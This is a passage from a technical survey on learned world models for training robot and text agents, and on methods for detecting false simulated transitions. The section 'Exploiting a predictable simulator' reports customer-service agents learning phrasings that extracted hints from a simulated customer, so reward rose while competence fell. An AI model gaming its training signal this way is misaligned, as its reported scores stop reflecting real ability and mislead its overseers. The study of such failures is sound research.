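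WorldGuide first adds failed attempts to the training data. It then pairs each successful segment with the most similar-looking failed segment from the same task, and trains the model to keep their predicted futures apart. On RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, the stages had these effects on success rates:

| Training of the world model | Standard scenes, % | Randomised scenes, % |
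|---|---|---|
| No world model | 80.1 | 80.2 |
| Successes only | 82.4 | 81.9 |
| Successes and failures | 83.0 | 83.5 |
| With matched pairs | 85.7 | 86.1 |

Adding failures helped less than pairing them with similar successes, and other evidence in *WorldGuide* suggests why. Even when the model had trained on failures, plain distance from a successful future distinguished good attempts from bad ones no better than guessing. A grasp and a near miss differ in only a small part of the scene, so a model can predict the rest very well and still get that part wrong.

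Training the world model on failures addresses the error more directly than discounting does. If the model learns to generate the missed grasp in the four-rollout example, the reward for closing early becomes 0 and all four advantages are correct. But this works only for failures like those in the data, and the policy fails in different ways as it changes. A detector could catch some of the remaining errors, although it also learns from recorded attempts and can go out of date in the same way. None of these studies compares the two approaches on the same world model.

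### Results on physical robots

The tests on physical robots are much smaller than those in simulation. The first row covers inserting a part with 5 millimetres of clearance, and the others combine two or three tasks.

| System | Robot | Successes before | Successes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMPO | Mobile ALOHA | 16 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| WoVR | Franka Panda | 46 of 90 | 72 of 90 |
| WoVR | AgileX Piper | 14 of 90 | 26 of 90 |
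| World-VLA-Loop, two rounds | Franka | 12 of 60 | 31 of 60 |
| HaWMPO | G1 | 27 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| WorldGuide | ARX LIFT2 | 7 of 60 | 11 of 60 |

"Before" means the imitation policy, except in the last row, where it means a different policy, π0.5, fine-tuned on the same demonstrations.

WoVR's gain on the Franka arm and World-VLA-Loop's gain are too large to be due to chance. *WoVR* ran 30 trials of each task and also tested WMPO on the same robots. On the Franka arm, the average success rate rose from 51.1% to 64.5% with WMPO and to 80.0% with WoVR. The gains varied a lot by task. Success at picking up a banana rose from 36.7% to 86.7%, but at opening a drawer WoVR had one more success than WMPO. On the Piper arm, which has noisier position readings, the average rose from 15.5% to 18.9% with WMPO, a gain of three successes in 90 trials, and to 28.9% with WoVR.

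WoVR left out its refresh on the physical robots to save effort, so these experiments don't test it. WoVR instead trained its world model on attempts by several versions of the imitation policy, saved at different stages of training, so that the data would contain a wider range of behaviour. Of these systems, only World-VLA-Loop has a published test of refreshing the model on a physical robot.

The evidence for the other two systems is weaker. HaWMPO succeeded three more times than WoVR in 40 trials on the G1 robot. WorldGuide succeeded four more times than π0.5 in 60 trials. After a mistake, WorldGuide's policy often repeated the same unsuccessful motion.

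## Language models that simulate text environments

Some agents work entirely through text, such as programs that book flights or repair software. Their environment's replies are text too, so a language model can write them. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines a language world model as a generator of the next observation,

$$\hat o_{t+1} = f_\theta(c,\, o_{\le t},\, a_{\le t}),$$

where $c$ is a prompt describing the environment and the rest is the history of observations and actions, including the latest action. To simulate a computer terminal, the prompt lists the allowed actions and the starting state, such as the installed software. The agent types a command, and the model writes what the screen should show. In many systems the simulator also writes the reward. The agent is usually a language model as well.

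### Ten points for dancing

In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, the false reward for dancing in a closet arose in a text adventure called Detective. One network served as both the teacher policy and the simulator, with a different prompt for each role. The teacher policy chose actions with records of earlier attempts at the game in its context, and the simulator wrote the game's replies.

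The teacher had chosen "dance" to try something silly. Although the simulated reply refused the action, the teacher then inferred from the ten points that amusing actions earn points. It next chose "sing", which the game doesn't support either.

The teacher read the ten points as a fact about the game and changed its behaviour at once, without any training update that used them as a numerical reward. A student trained to copy the teacher's decisions would then learn to sing in closets, even though the student's own training uses no rewards.

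A text agent normally rereads the whole history before each decision, so a false sentence in the tenth reply of a 100-decision rollout stays in its input for the remaining 90 decisions. WMPO's video model uses only the last four frames, so an older error affects later frames only through effects still visible in those four.

In another rollout, the simulator wrote the agent's next move as part of an observation. After the command "go west", it described the closet and a pistol on the floor, then added "take small black pistol". The history now contained a decision that the teacher hadn't made, but no reply showing whether the pistol had been picked up. Using one network as both simulator and agent may have contributed, since a description in a game transcript is normally followed by a move.

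A program can catch this second error exactly by looking for the tags that mark an agent's answer. It could also reject replies that both refuse an action and reward it, but only if it recognises every way of phrasing a refusal. Both rollouts are illustrations, and the study doesn't estimate how common such errors are.

### Stopping before the first simulated reply

The study's alternative, which it calls Experience Distillation, starts from recorded games. At each point in a recording, the teacher decides what it would do next, with the earlier attempts in its context. The student sees only the current game up to that point and learns to make the same decision, by minimising

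$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a'_t \mid h_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the recorded history and $a'_t$ the teacher's decision. The example ends there. Every observation in it came from the real game, so there is no simulated reply to be wrong.

The researchers compared this with a version in which the teacher makes two decisions, with one simulated reply between them. The scores below are percentages of each game's maximum. The models are in-house. The trained students played the real games without the earlier attempts in context.

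| Game | Before training | Earlier attempts in context | One decision | Two decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acorncourt | 17.2 | 38.5 | 34.9 | 53.6 |
| Balances | 15.9 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 21.6 |
| Detective | 31.3 | 90.8 | 82.9 | 71.8 |
| Enter | 40.2 | 68.5 | 59.7 | 38.5 |
| Inhumane | 5.9 | 36.5 | 36.5 | 14.9 |
| Average | 22.1 | 54.8 | 49.8 | 40.1 |

On average, one-step training kept 84% of the gain the model got from having the earlier attempts in context, and two-step training kept 57%. Acorncourt raised the two-step average considerably, because the two-step student did better there than the model with the attempts in context. Across the other four games, the two-step student kept only 29% of the gain, and in Enter it ended up slightly worse than before training. The researchers also tried rollouts of up to 100 decisions, but only on Detective, where the student scored 42.7 and kept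 19% of the gain.

That is a large loss for a single simulated reply, but the scores don't show how much came from fabricated rewards rather than other errors.

Stopping early prevents "sing" but not "dance", because the teacher chose to dance before it had seen the false points. If a recorded game passes through that closet, the student will learn to dance there. The method never tests whether the teacher's decision works. The student also gets no practice in places the recordings never reached, so if the teacher's better move would open a new room, no example shows what to do inside it. A second simulated step could supply one, which might explain the result in Acorncourt, though one game is weak evidence.

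More real play can fill that gap. In a separate experiment on six games, the researchers repeatedly collected four attempts per game and distilled them. After five rounds, or 20 attempts per game, the average score had risen from 7.1 to 47.0.

The method uses few real attempts but a lot of computation. On 749 software-repair tasks, it raised the success rate from 5.3% to 51.4%, compared with 76.4% when the model had its earlier attempts in context. The teacher wrote about 172 million tokens (word fragments), nearly three times as many as the recorded experience contained. With a sixteenth as many generated sequences, the student kept 32% of the gain from having earlier attempts in context, instead of 65%. For six games, packing successive decisions from one recording into a single training sequence cut the training steps from 768 to 64 and the total time by more than a factor of ten, with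 about the same scores.

In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the agent predicts the next state as part of its reasoning, and a program replaces each prediction with the true state before the agent trains on it. This keeps false states out of training. Reinforcement learning then takes place in the real environment, so the approach does not reduce the real interaction needed at that stage.

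### Agents trained on simulated websites and office software

Long simulated rollouts can still produce good agents. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on recorded interactions to act as the environment. In their system, DreamGym, the model receives the history, the task and similar past examples. It reasons about what the agent's action would do, then writes the next state and the reward, which is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. DreamGym represents web pages as plain lists of elements, so the model doesn't have to reproduce their code.

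The researchers tested the trained agents on three benchmarks: WebShop (online shopping), ALFWorld (household tasks) and WebArena-Lite (realistic websites). The table gives average success rates for three agents trained with GRPO, the group-relative method that the robot systems use.

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 real steps | 64.4 | 72.0 | 6.5 |
| Simulation only | 63.8 | 66.5 | 11.7 |
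| Simulation, then 5,000 real steps | 72.5 | 74.4 | 11.6 |

Training only in simulation nearly matched real training in WebShop and fell 5.5 points short in ALFWorld. Adding a small amount of real experience afterwards raised performance above that of real training alone. Simulation's advantage on WebArena-Lite reflects the difficulty of real training as much as the quality of the simulator, because those websites are slow and hard to reset. Success rates there are also still low. The paper's text reports a rate above 30%, but its results table lists 9.1% to 14.5% for agents trained only in simulation.

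Removing the simulator's reasoning step lowered the agents' success rate from 63.9% to 55.8% in WebShop and from 13.3% to 7.3% in WebArena-Lite. According to GPT-4o's grades of a sample of rollouts, the simulator's replies without this step contained more false content and were less informative. Either change could have hurt the agents.

In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to simulate the responses of office software and to judge whether the agent had finished the task. They trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on tasks involving one application and tested it in the real benchmark software on tasks involving two or three. The agent completed 57.8% of two-application tasks before reinforcement learning, 60.8% after training in the real software and 64.7% after training in the simulation. For three-application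 tasks, the figures were 27.3%, 28.6% and 34.5%. Judging from the percentages, the two tests appear to have contained 51 and 55 tasks, so the agent trained in simulation completed only about two more tasks than the one trained in the real software on the first test and about three more on the second.

Li and colleagues think the simulator helped because its error messages were more informative than the short, fixed ones from the real software. When an action failed, the simulator described the problem, for example that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break, and the agent changed its plan. Such a reply is technically a false transition, but it is useful as long as the explanation is correct. If there were no lunch break, the agent would learn to avoid a conflict that doesn't exist.

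Good results in one environment don't guarantee good results elsewhere. *Agent-World* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter agent trained by simulation did well on the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench but poorly on two other tests of tool use, MCP-Mark and BFCL V4. *From Word to World* (2025) finds that the gains from text simulators depend on how well the training data covers the agent's behaviour and how complex the environment is.

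### Right reply, wrong state

Text can hide an error that a picture would show. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent deletes a file and the terminal prints nothing informative. An attempt to read the file many turns later should produce an error. A simulator that works only from the transcript has to infer the deletion and remember it, because no earlier reply mentions that the file is gone.

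In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models predict such hidden changes correctly. They collected 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments and ran the real code to get the correct reply and the stored data after each call. They then gave seven language models the call, the tool's source code and the stored data from before the call, and asked them to predict the reply and the new stored data.

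The models left the data unchanged at least 99% of the time when a call should have changed nothing, but they got the new data entirely right in 10% to 23% of cases when a call should have changed something. Accuracy ranged from 36% to 72% for calls that changed one entry, and no model exceeded 4% for calls that changed five.

The replies were often correct even when the updates were wrong. For four of the models, on calls with three or more changes, 50% to 64% of the wrong updates came with a reply that exactly matched the real one. Suppose an agent buys shares in a fund, and the simulator replies that the purchase succeeded and adds the shares but doesn't deduct the cash. Nothing looks wrong at that step, but the agent can later spend the same money again, and a policy trained in the simulator could learn to do so.

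These figures probably overstate the problem in some ways. The models ran without their reasoning modes, and a single unpredictable entry, such as a timestamp, makes the whole update count as wrong. On the other hand, a simulator working from a transcript isn't given the correct data again at each step, so its mistakes can accumulate. Liu and colleagues didn't train agents in these simulations, so the effect on a policy is unknown.

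This exact scoring is possible because the environments are programs. No comparable program can check whether a video of a gripper shows what a real gripper would have done. But when an environment's code is available, running it is often simpler than simulating it, so simulators are most useful when the code is unavailable. Long and colleagues built Trace2Env for such cases. It extracts the environment's rules from old transcripts and stores the current state separately from the conversation. The language model proposes a reply and a list of changes to the state, and a program checks the changes against the rules before saving them. In two text games, actions that agents chose in Trace2Env remained valid when replayed in the real game more often than actions chosen in an ordinary prompted simulator. The program could still accept a false change if the rule against it is missing from the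 transcripts.

A simulator can also run code to work out its replies. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) uses such a simulator to help agents that are already trained, rather than to train them. Removing the simulator's ability to run code lowered success on all three benchmarks.

### Exploiting a predictable simulator

Customer-service agents often train with a language model playing the customer. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes agents that learned phrasings which drew extra hints or favourable answers from the particular model they trained with. When the simulated customer's sampling temperature was 0.1, the training reward kept rising while the agent's actual competence fell. At a temperature of 1.0, performance did not decline. Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy for the vanishing fireballs also used a higher sampling temperature.

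Randomness doesn't correct a simulator that is consistently wrong. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for agents that write and test machine-learning programs, where a language model predicts each program's score because running them all is slow. The paper's bound on the agent's final shortfall contains a term proportional to the square of the largest systematic prediction error. As in Timor and colleagues' analysis, more training doesn't remove the effect of such errors. The harmful errors are those that favour some programs over others, because GRPO subtracts the group's average score and so cancels any error that is the same for every program in the group.

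Yang and colleagues therefore run the programs in about 10% of the groups for real. They use the results to fit a curve that converts predicted scores into real ones, and refit it as training continues. The real groups also get more weight in the update. At the end of a warm-up phase, each has twice the weight of a simulated group, which gives the real groups about 18% of the total. If the squared prediction error then triples, their share rises to 31%.

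The curve can never slope downward, so if the model predicts 0.8 for a broken program and 0.6 for a working one, the correction can bring the two scores together but can't put the working program ahead. Only the groups with real runs can do that. Even so, training was three to four times faster than with real runs throughout, and the resulting agents performed as well or better.

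## Detecting false transitions before they reach the policy

Actually running a tenth of an agent's programs exposes many of a simulator's errors, but robots and cars can't try out every doubtful action. Researchers have therefore developed tests, based on four sources of evidence, that screen generated transitions before a policy relies on them. The corridor robot, whose model lets it drive through a closed door, illustrates what each kind of test can catch and miss.

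| Source of evidence | What the test calculates | Error it can catch | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own uncertainty | How far several predictions of the same step differ | A step onto tiles missing from the log, if the predictions differ | The drive through the closed door, because every model predicts it |
| An outside reference | How far a step departs from a physical law or a written rule | The drive through the closed door | A smooth roll over the waxed tile, if no rule mentions wax |
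| Coverage of the training data | How often the log contains the chosen action in that situation | A wrong prediction for driving past the button, if the log contains only presses there | The drive through the closed door, because the log contains thirty such pushes |
| Real execution | The difference between the generated and the real next state | Any of these, once the real robot tries the step | A wheel slip that doesn't happen during the trial |

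### Ensemble disagreement and the first penalties

The most common uncertainty test trains several models on the same log from different random starting weights, then measures how far their predictions spread. If model $k$ of $K$ predicts $f_k(s,a)$ and the mean prediction is $\bar f(s,a)$, the spread is

$$u(s,a) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|f_k(s,a)-\bar f(s,a)\|^2.$$

Suppose three of five models predict that the robot's next tile is tile 5, and the other two predict tile 4. The mean is 4.6 and $u$ is 0.3. At the closed door, all five predict tile 7, so $u$ is 0. Hansen and Wang's three warning signals for video models also belong to this group, although they require only one model.

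In 2020, two research groups used uncertainty to make unfamiliar parts of a model unattractive to the policy. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from each generated reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a).$$

If $u$ is never smaller than the model's true error and λ is large enough, the penalised return never exceeds the real one, so a policy that scores well despite the penalty also does well in reality. The required penalty is severe. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, λ is 99, so an estimated error of 0.01 lowers the reward by almost a full point.

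In practice, Yu and colleagues treated λ as a setting to choose and used an estimate of $u$ that has no guarantee. Each of their models outputs a bell curve for the next state, and the penalty is the largest standard deviation among them. A slippery floor would therefore lead to a penalty even if every model predicted the probability of slipping perfectly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the penalty in such methods as ensemble disagreement, but this penalty doesn't measure how much the models disagree.

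The penalty raised the score on 11 of 12 benchmark logs compared with the unpenalised method that MOPO builds on. The exception was Hopper medium-expert, where the score fell from 56.0 to 23.7. Policies trained with the penalty could still learn new behaviour. When the simulated HalfCheetah had to learn to jump using a log of running, MOPO's return was 4,017, compared with 2,971 without the penalty and 1,809 for the best trajectory in the log.

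*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) sets a hard limit by dividing state–action pairs into known and unknown. Any unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the policy can't leave and where it loses points at every step. According to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the practical version treats a pair as unknown when any two predictions in the ensemble differ by more than a threshold.

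The two methods differ in how they treat a route with one unfamiliar step. Suppose the corridor log contains no moves forward from tile 5, but the model predicts them correctly. With a penalty of 1 for that step, the correct trip is still worth 3.87 − 0.53 = 3.34, so the policy learns to take it. With a hard limit, the trip ends in HALT and the policy never reaches the charger.

Kidambi and colleagues derive a bound on how much return a policy can lose through this caution. The bound is larger the sooner the best policy would enter the unknown region. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, it allows a loss of up to 73 in discounted return if that happens after 100 steps, and up to 1.3 if it happens after 500.

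Later methods adapted both ideas. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends uncertain rollouts and gives no further reward, instead of giving a negative one. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies MOPO's penalty to policies for physical robots.

### Penalties and perfect dynamics

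If penalties help by steering the policy away from false transitions, a perfect model should need no penalty. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing the learned dynamics with the true ones and leaving the rest of the training unchanged. With no model error, every uncertainty penalty becomes zero. The table shows results for six of the nine logs, on a scale where 100 is expert performance.

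| Log | Penalty method, learned dynamics | Penalty method, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

The policies for Hopper and Walker2d collapsed even though their training data contained no false transitions. Sims and colleagues trace the collapse to short rollouts. Each rollout starts from a logged state and lasts only a few steps, so the policy can reach some states only in the final step. Training uses the values of these edge-of-reach states as targets for earlier states, but no rollout continues from them, so it never corrects their values.

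This can mislead a policy in the corridor. Suppose the door is open, the log covers only tiles 3 to 9, and rollouts last two steps. From tile 3, the robot can back up to tile 2 and then to tile 1, where the rollout ends. If the value of tile 1 happens to start at 8, backing up appears to be worth 7.2 from tile 2 and 6.48 from tile 3. Driving from tile 3 to the charger is worth 5.90, so the policy backs away from the charger even though every transition is correct. The effect resembles Aminmansour and colleagues' hallucinated values, except that tile 1 exists.

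In a simple two-dimensional task with exact dynamics, inserting the correct values at edge-of-reach states fixed the failure. This changed the values of only 0.4% of the states. The practical remedy, RAVL, trains several value functions and uses the lowest of their estimates as the target:

$$r + \gamma \min_i Q_i(s', \pi(s')).$$

The estimates differ most at states whose values training never updates, so taking the minimum lowers the values there.

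Uncertainty penalties may work partly by accident. Model uncertainty tends to rise with distance from the logged states, and edge-of-reach states tend to be far from them, so a penalty meant to discourage false transitions also discourages approaching edge-of-reach states. Sims and colleagues found that the penalties were positively correlated with disagreement among the value functions.

They argue that this accounts for most of the benefit on these benchmarks. Without a penalty, value estimates in Walker2d grew exponentially. False rewards would have had to be around 100 million to explain values that large, but the learned model's rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the real ones. Even a perfect detector would have rejected none of the exact model's transitions, and the policies would still have failed. A good score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a penalty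 detects false transitions.

Sims and colleagues note that learned models of these tasks are very accurate, and they treat dynamics error as a separate problem that may need its own penalty. Their study therefore doesn't show that model errors are harmless. The edge-of-reach problem also arises only when values are estimated at the ends of short rollouts. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller used no value estimates, so its exploitation of the VizDoom model must have had another cause.

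### Discarding doubtful rollouts

Penalizing doubtful transitions leaves them in the training data. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng et al., 2026) removes whole rollouts instead. Five small networks predict the encoded next image, and the variance of their predictions measures uncertainty.

Uncertainty normally rises as a rollout gets longer, so one threshold for all steps would mostly reject late ones, including useful exploration. The filter therefore keeps a running mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ for each step number $t$. It flags a step if

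$$u_t > \mu_t + 2\sigma_t,$$

and discards the rollout if at least 25% of its steps have flags. A 16-step rollout survives with three flagged steps but not with four.

After 100,000 training steps in the CARLA driving simulator, the resulting policy drove an average of 502 metres, compared with 391 for Dreamer 3, on which the method builds. Its crash score was also higher, 3,064 compared with 2,449, but about the same per metre. The full method also rewards the policy for exploring uncertain states, so the filter didn't produce the whole gain. In a separate test, the filter alone improved on Dreamer 3.

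The 25% rule would miss the corridor's most harmful rollout. Even if the networks disagreed strongly at the closed door, only one of the trip's nine steps (11%) would be flagged, and the trip would stay in the training data. The threshold for flagging a step also depends on the running mean, which rises if the model becomes less accurate in most rollouts at once, so the number of flags may hardly change.

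*Beyond Static Datasets* (Agand and Chen, 2026) checks each transition with three tests and keeps only those that pass all three. In the first, an autoencoder checks whether the state and action resemble the logged data. The second test alters the input slightly and measures how much the prediction changes. The third repeats the prediction three times with different parts of the network switched off and measures how much the results vary.

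Removing the autoencoder, which tests coverage, reduced the average score by 61%, compared with 6% for removing the repeated predictions and 2% for removing the altered inputs. The autoencoder also cuts off rollouts that stray too far and reduces the rewards of borderline transitions, so removing it disables three safeguards.

On logs of random behaviour, the full method averaged 23.0, compared with 18.7 for the same kind of learner without generated data. On expert logs, it scored 102.4, below the other learner's 106.1. The gain on the random logs may not be due to the filter. Agand and Chen trained their world model on random, medium and expert logs together, so the model may have passed on information from the expert data.

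### Checking rollouts against physics

An outside reference can catch errors that a model makes with complete confidence. *IMPLY* (Mehta and Baviskar, 2026) tests predictions of how far an object slides when a puck hits it. The distance depends on the puck's speed $v$ and the object's mass $m$ and friction $\mu$. A physics simulator supplies a table $f(v,m,\mu)$ of the logarithm of that distance.

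The world model generates pushes at several speeds $v_k$, with slides of length $\hat d_k$. The program then searches for the one object that best explains them all:

$$(\hat m,\hat\mu) = \arg\min_{m,\mu}\sum_k\bigl(f(v_k,m,\mu)-\log\hat d_k\bigr)^2.$$

If the remaining error is large, no single object could have produced these slides. But a small error doesn't mean the model has the right object, so the program adds two real pushes of the object to the same fit, a step Mehta and Baviskar call anchoring.

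Suppose a block slides 20 cm at 1 m/s and 80 cm at 2 m/s, so the distance in centimeters is 20 times the square of the speed. A world model generates the same slides for every block, using the distances for a typical one, which are 10, 40 and 90 cm at 1, 2 and 3 m/s. A factor of 10 fits all three generated slides with zero error. When the fit also includes the two real slides, no single factor fits all five, and the root-mean-square error in the natural logarithm of the distance rises to 0.34.

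Mehta and Baviskar tested the method on 200 objects, using artificial models with known faults. The table gives the average error of the fit.

| Artificial model | Generated pushes only | With two real pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct physics | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Different physics in each rollout | 0.310 | 0.276 |
| Same typical object every time | 0.006 | 0.165 |
| Object never moves | 4.715 | 4.114 |

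Without the real pushes, the model that ignores the object looks almost as good as the correct one. Rollouts in which nothing moves stand out with or without them, because no object in the simulator's table stays still at every speed.

A frozen rollout passes some other consistency tests. Mehta and Baviskar cite one by Ruan and colleagues, which compares the generated actions with the generated frames and favors futures that agree with one another. Frozen rollouts probably pass because still frames fit an action with no visible effect, and several frozen futures agree perfectly. Such a test compares the model's outputs only with each other, so it can't reveal that a real object would have moved.

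The same problem appeared in V-JEPA 2-AC, a learned model that predicts image features. Its predictions closely followed the differences between objects when its input included two real pushes of the right object (a correlation of 0.91), but not when the pushes were of another object (0.05). The test without anchoring gave the better score to the right version for 52% of 300 objects, which is close to chance, while the anchored test did so for 73%.

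The anchored score also helped choose among three sets of rollouts for each object. The chosen sets had an average error of 0.306, compared with 0.303 for a perfect choice and 0.645 for a random one.

The method requires a reliable simulator and a chance to push the object first. It also measures only the distance, so it would accept a prediction in which the object passes through an obstacle and stops in the right place. Reading the distance from generated images adds noise. With errors of about 20%, the artificial model that ignores the object scored worse than the correct one with probability 0.78, down from 1.00.

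### Checking steps against written rules

A rule checker needs no simulation. For the corridor, a program could apply four rules to every generated step:

- The tile number changes by at most one.
- The robot can't cross between tiles 6 and 7 while the door is closed.
- The door opens only when the robot presses the button on tile 3.
- Only reaching tile 9 earns points.

These rules reject the drive through the closed door and the ten points awarded one tile early. They accept the smooth roll over the waxed tile because moving from tile 4 to tile 5 is normally legal. They also can't detect that wheel slips are missing.

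Trace2Env, Long and colleagues' text simulator, applies this kind of checker to changes in its stored state. For example, a rule that every purchase reduces the cash balance would catch a simulator that adds shares to an account without deducting their price.

Rule checkers work best when the state consists of explicit values, such as positions or account balances. For video, another program first has to find and track the objects. If it fails to detect a ball in one frame, the ball may seem to have vanished, and the checker will reject a correct rollout.

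### Locating and correcting errors

*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) learns its reference from real transitions. Its world model represents each image as 196 codes, one per patch. The method adds random noise to a real next state and trains a separate network to predict the direction back to the original. The network receives the current state but never the world model's predictions.

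This training teaches the network the score, the direction in which the probability of a next state rises fastest:

$$s(z' \mid z) = \nabla_{z'}\log p(z' \mid z).$$

Suppose the robot's only possible next position is 5, and the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.5. The score at position $x$ is then $(5-x)/\sigma^2$. If the world model predicts 5.5, the score is −2. Alrasheed and colleagues use it in three ways:

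1. To detect an error, they take the squared length of the score, which is 4 here and would be 0 for a correct prediction.
2. To locate it, they calculate the length separately for each image patch.
3. To correct it, they multiply the score by $\sigma^2$, which gives −0.5 and moves the prediction back to 5. The full method makes the correction in small steps and keeps the result close to the original prediction.

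MEND was tested in two simulated navigation tasks, Wall and PointMaze. It gave a worse prediction a higher score than a better one with probability 0.80 in Wall and 0.69 in PointMaze. These tests counted the worse half of the predictions as incorrect, so the figures don't measure how well MEND detects impossible events. MEND was better at locating the wrong patches in PointMaze, where its average precision was 0.87, compared with 0.71 in Wall and 0.50 for guessing.

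The corrections improved nearly every prediction, but only slightly, reducing the error by 6.4% in Wall and 3.0% in PointMaze. In longer Wall rollouts with a correction at every step, the error at step 9 fell from 2.83 to 2.73. That was still well above the uncorrected error of 1.77 at the first step. The study didn't test whether the corrections lead to better actions.

MEND's score doesn't depend on the action, so it can miss a predicted result that would be correct for a different action. Suppose the robot drives forward from tile 3, but the model predicts that it stays there and the door opens. Pressing the button would have that result, so the score is low. Alrasheed and colleagues also tried inferring the action from the two states and comparing it with the actual one, but this detected errors no better than chance (0.49). They explain that the world model receives the action as input,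 so even its wrong predictions usually fit that action.

### A certificate based on coverage

Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, evaluate the decisions that a planner makes with a world model, rather than transitions or rollouts as the methods above do. In their method, CURE, the model generates a separate video for each candidate action, a program scores the outcomes, and the planner chooses among the actions, favoring those that are common in the log.

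The certificate estimates whether the planner would do at least as well in reality as a policy that always takes some fixed action $b$. Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the real average score of action $a$ in scene $x$, $\hat u(x,a)$ the predicted score, and $\delta = \mu - \hat u$ the error.

1. The planner's real advantage over $b$ is its predicted advantage plus a correction for errors. If π is the planner's distribution over actions, the correction is
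$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,\delta(x,a) - \delta(x,b).$$
2. The log shows errors only for actions that someone took. The method therefore weights each logged action by $\alpha_\pi = \pi/\pi_{\log}$, which is how much more often the planner takes it than the log does. With $\alpha_b$ as the matching weight for always taking $b$, the correction becomes an average over the log, $\mathbb{E}[(\alpha_\pi-\alpha_b)\,\delta]$.
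3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average can't exceed $\varepsilon\,\|\alpha_\pi-\alpha_b\|$ in size, where ε is the root-mean-square error and the double bars denote a root mean square over the log. Errors that are the same for every action in a scene don't affect the choice, so the method removes them before calculating ε.
4. Subtracting this worst case from the predicted advantage gives the certificate:
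$$\mathrm{Cert}_b = \mathbb{E}[\hat u_\pi-\hat u_b] - \hat\varepsilon\,\|\hat\alpha_b-\hat\alpha_\pi\|.$$

Here $\hat u_\pi$ and $\hat u_b$ are the predicted scores of the planner and action $b$, and the other hats mark estimates. The world model passes if the certificate is above −τ for every $b$, where τ is a small tolerance.

Suppose the planner always chooses push A, the model predicts that A will beat push B by 0.4, and ε is 0.05. B makes up half of the log. If A makes up 25% of it, the weights are 4 for A and 2 for B, and the coverage term is √(0.25 × 4² + 0.5 × 2²) = 2.45. The certificate is then 0.4 − 0.05 × 2.45 = 0.28. If A makes up only 0.5%, its weight is 200, the coverage term is 14.2, and the certificate falls to −0.31, because the log contains too little evidence to support the same prediction.

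The researchers applied a version of the certificate for single decisions to Language-Table, a simulated task in which a robot pushes blocks. They scaled regret so that the best available action scores 0 and a random one averages 1. The certificate marked 22% of decisions as trustworthy, and these had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. Video quality could not replace the certificate, because the 22% of decisions with the best PSNR, a measure of video quality, had a higher average regret (0.49) than the others (0.26).

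Part of this difference reflects how much useful data each world model had. Among models trained on well-covered actions, 37% of decisions passed, compared with 4% when coverage was very low. Within a single model, the certificate's rank correlation with regret was weaker but still useful (−0.40), while PSNR's was close to zero (−0.03).

Uncertainty penalties were fairly competitive with CURE, Kim and colleagues' method. Across four sets of tasks with low coverage, a cautious rule based on ten world models had an average regret of 0.43, compared with 0.39 for CURE. CURE needs only one world model at a time, but it also chooses among three ways of training that model, so the certificate may not account for the whole difference in regret.

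The certificate for a single decision compares the chosen action only with actions that the log covers well enough, so it could miss a much better action that is absent from the log. The formula also uses the model's average error, so it may be too lenient in a scene where the model is unusually inaccurate, as it is at the closed door.

Planning one action per video also keeps the weights manageable. The weights for a sequence of actions would multiply at every step, so a direct extension of the certificate would reject most long plans unless they stayed very close to logged behaviour.

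### Trying the action for real

The most direct test is to take the same action in the real environment and measure the distance between the generated next state and the real one. This would catch a transition in which the agent walks through a closed door, even if nobody had written a rule about doors.

CURE uses real execution to fill gaps in coverage. For each action $b$ in scene $x$, it calculates how many recordings are missing:

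$$d(x,b) = n\left[\frac{1}{|\mathcal B|\,M}-\hat\pi_{\log}(b \mid x)\right]_+,$$

where $n$ is the number of recordings, $|\mathcal B|$ the number of possible actions and $M$ the largest acceptable weight. The plus sign means that negative results count as zero. With 10,000 recordings, 20 actions and a maximum weight of 10, each action needs 50 recordings. An action with only 10 is 40 short.

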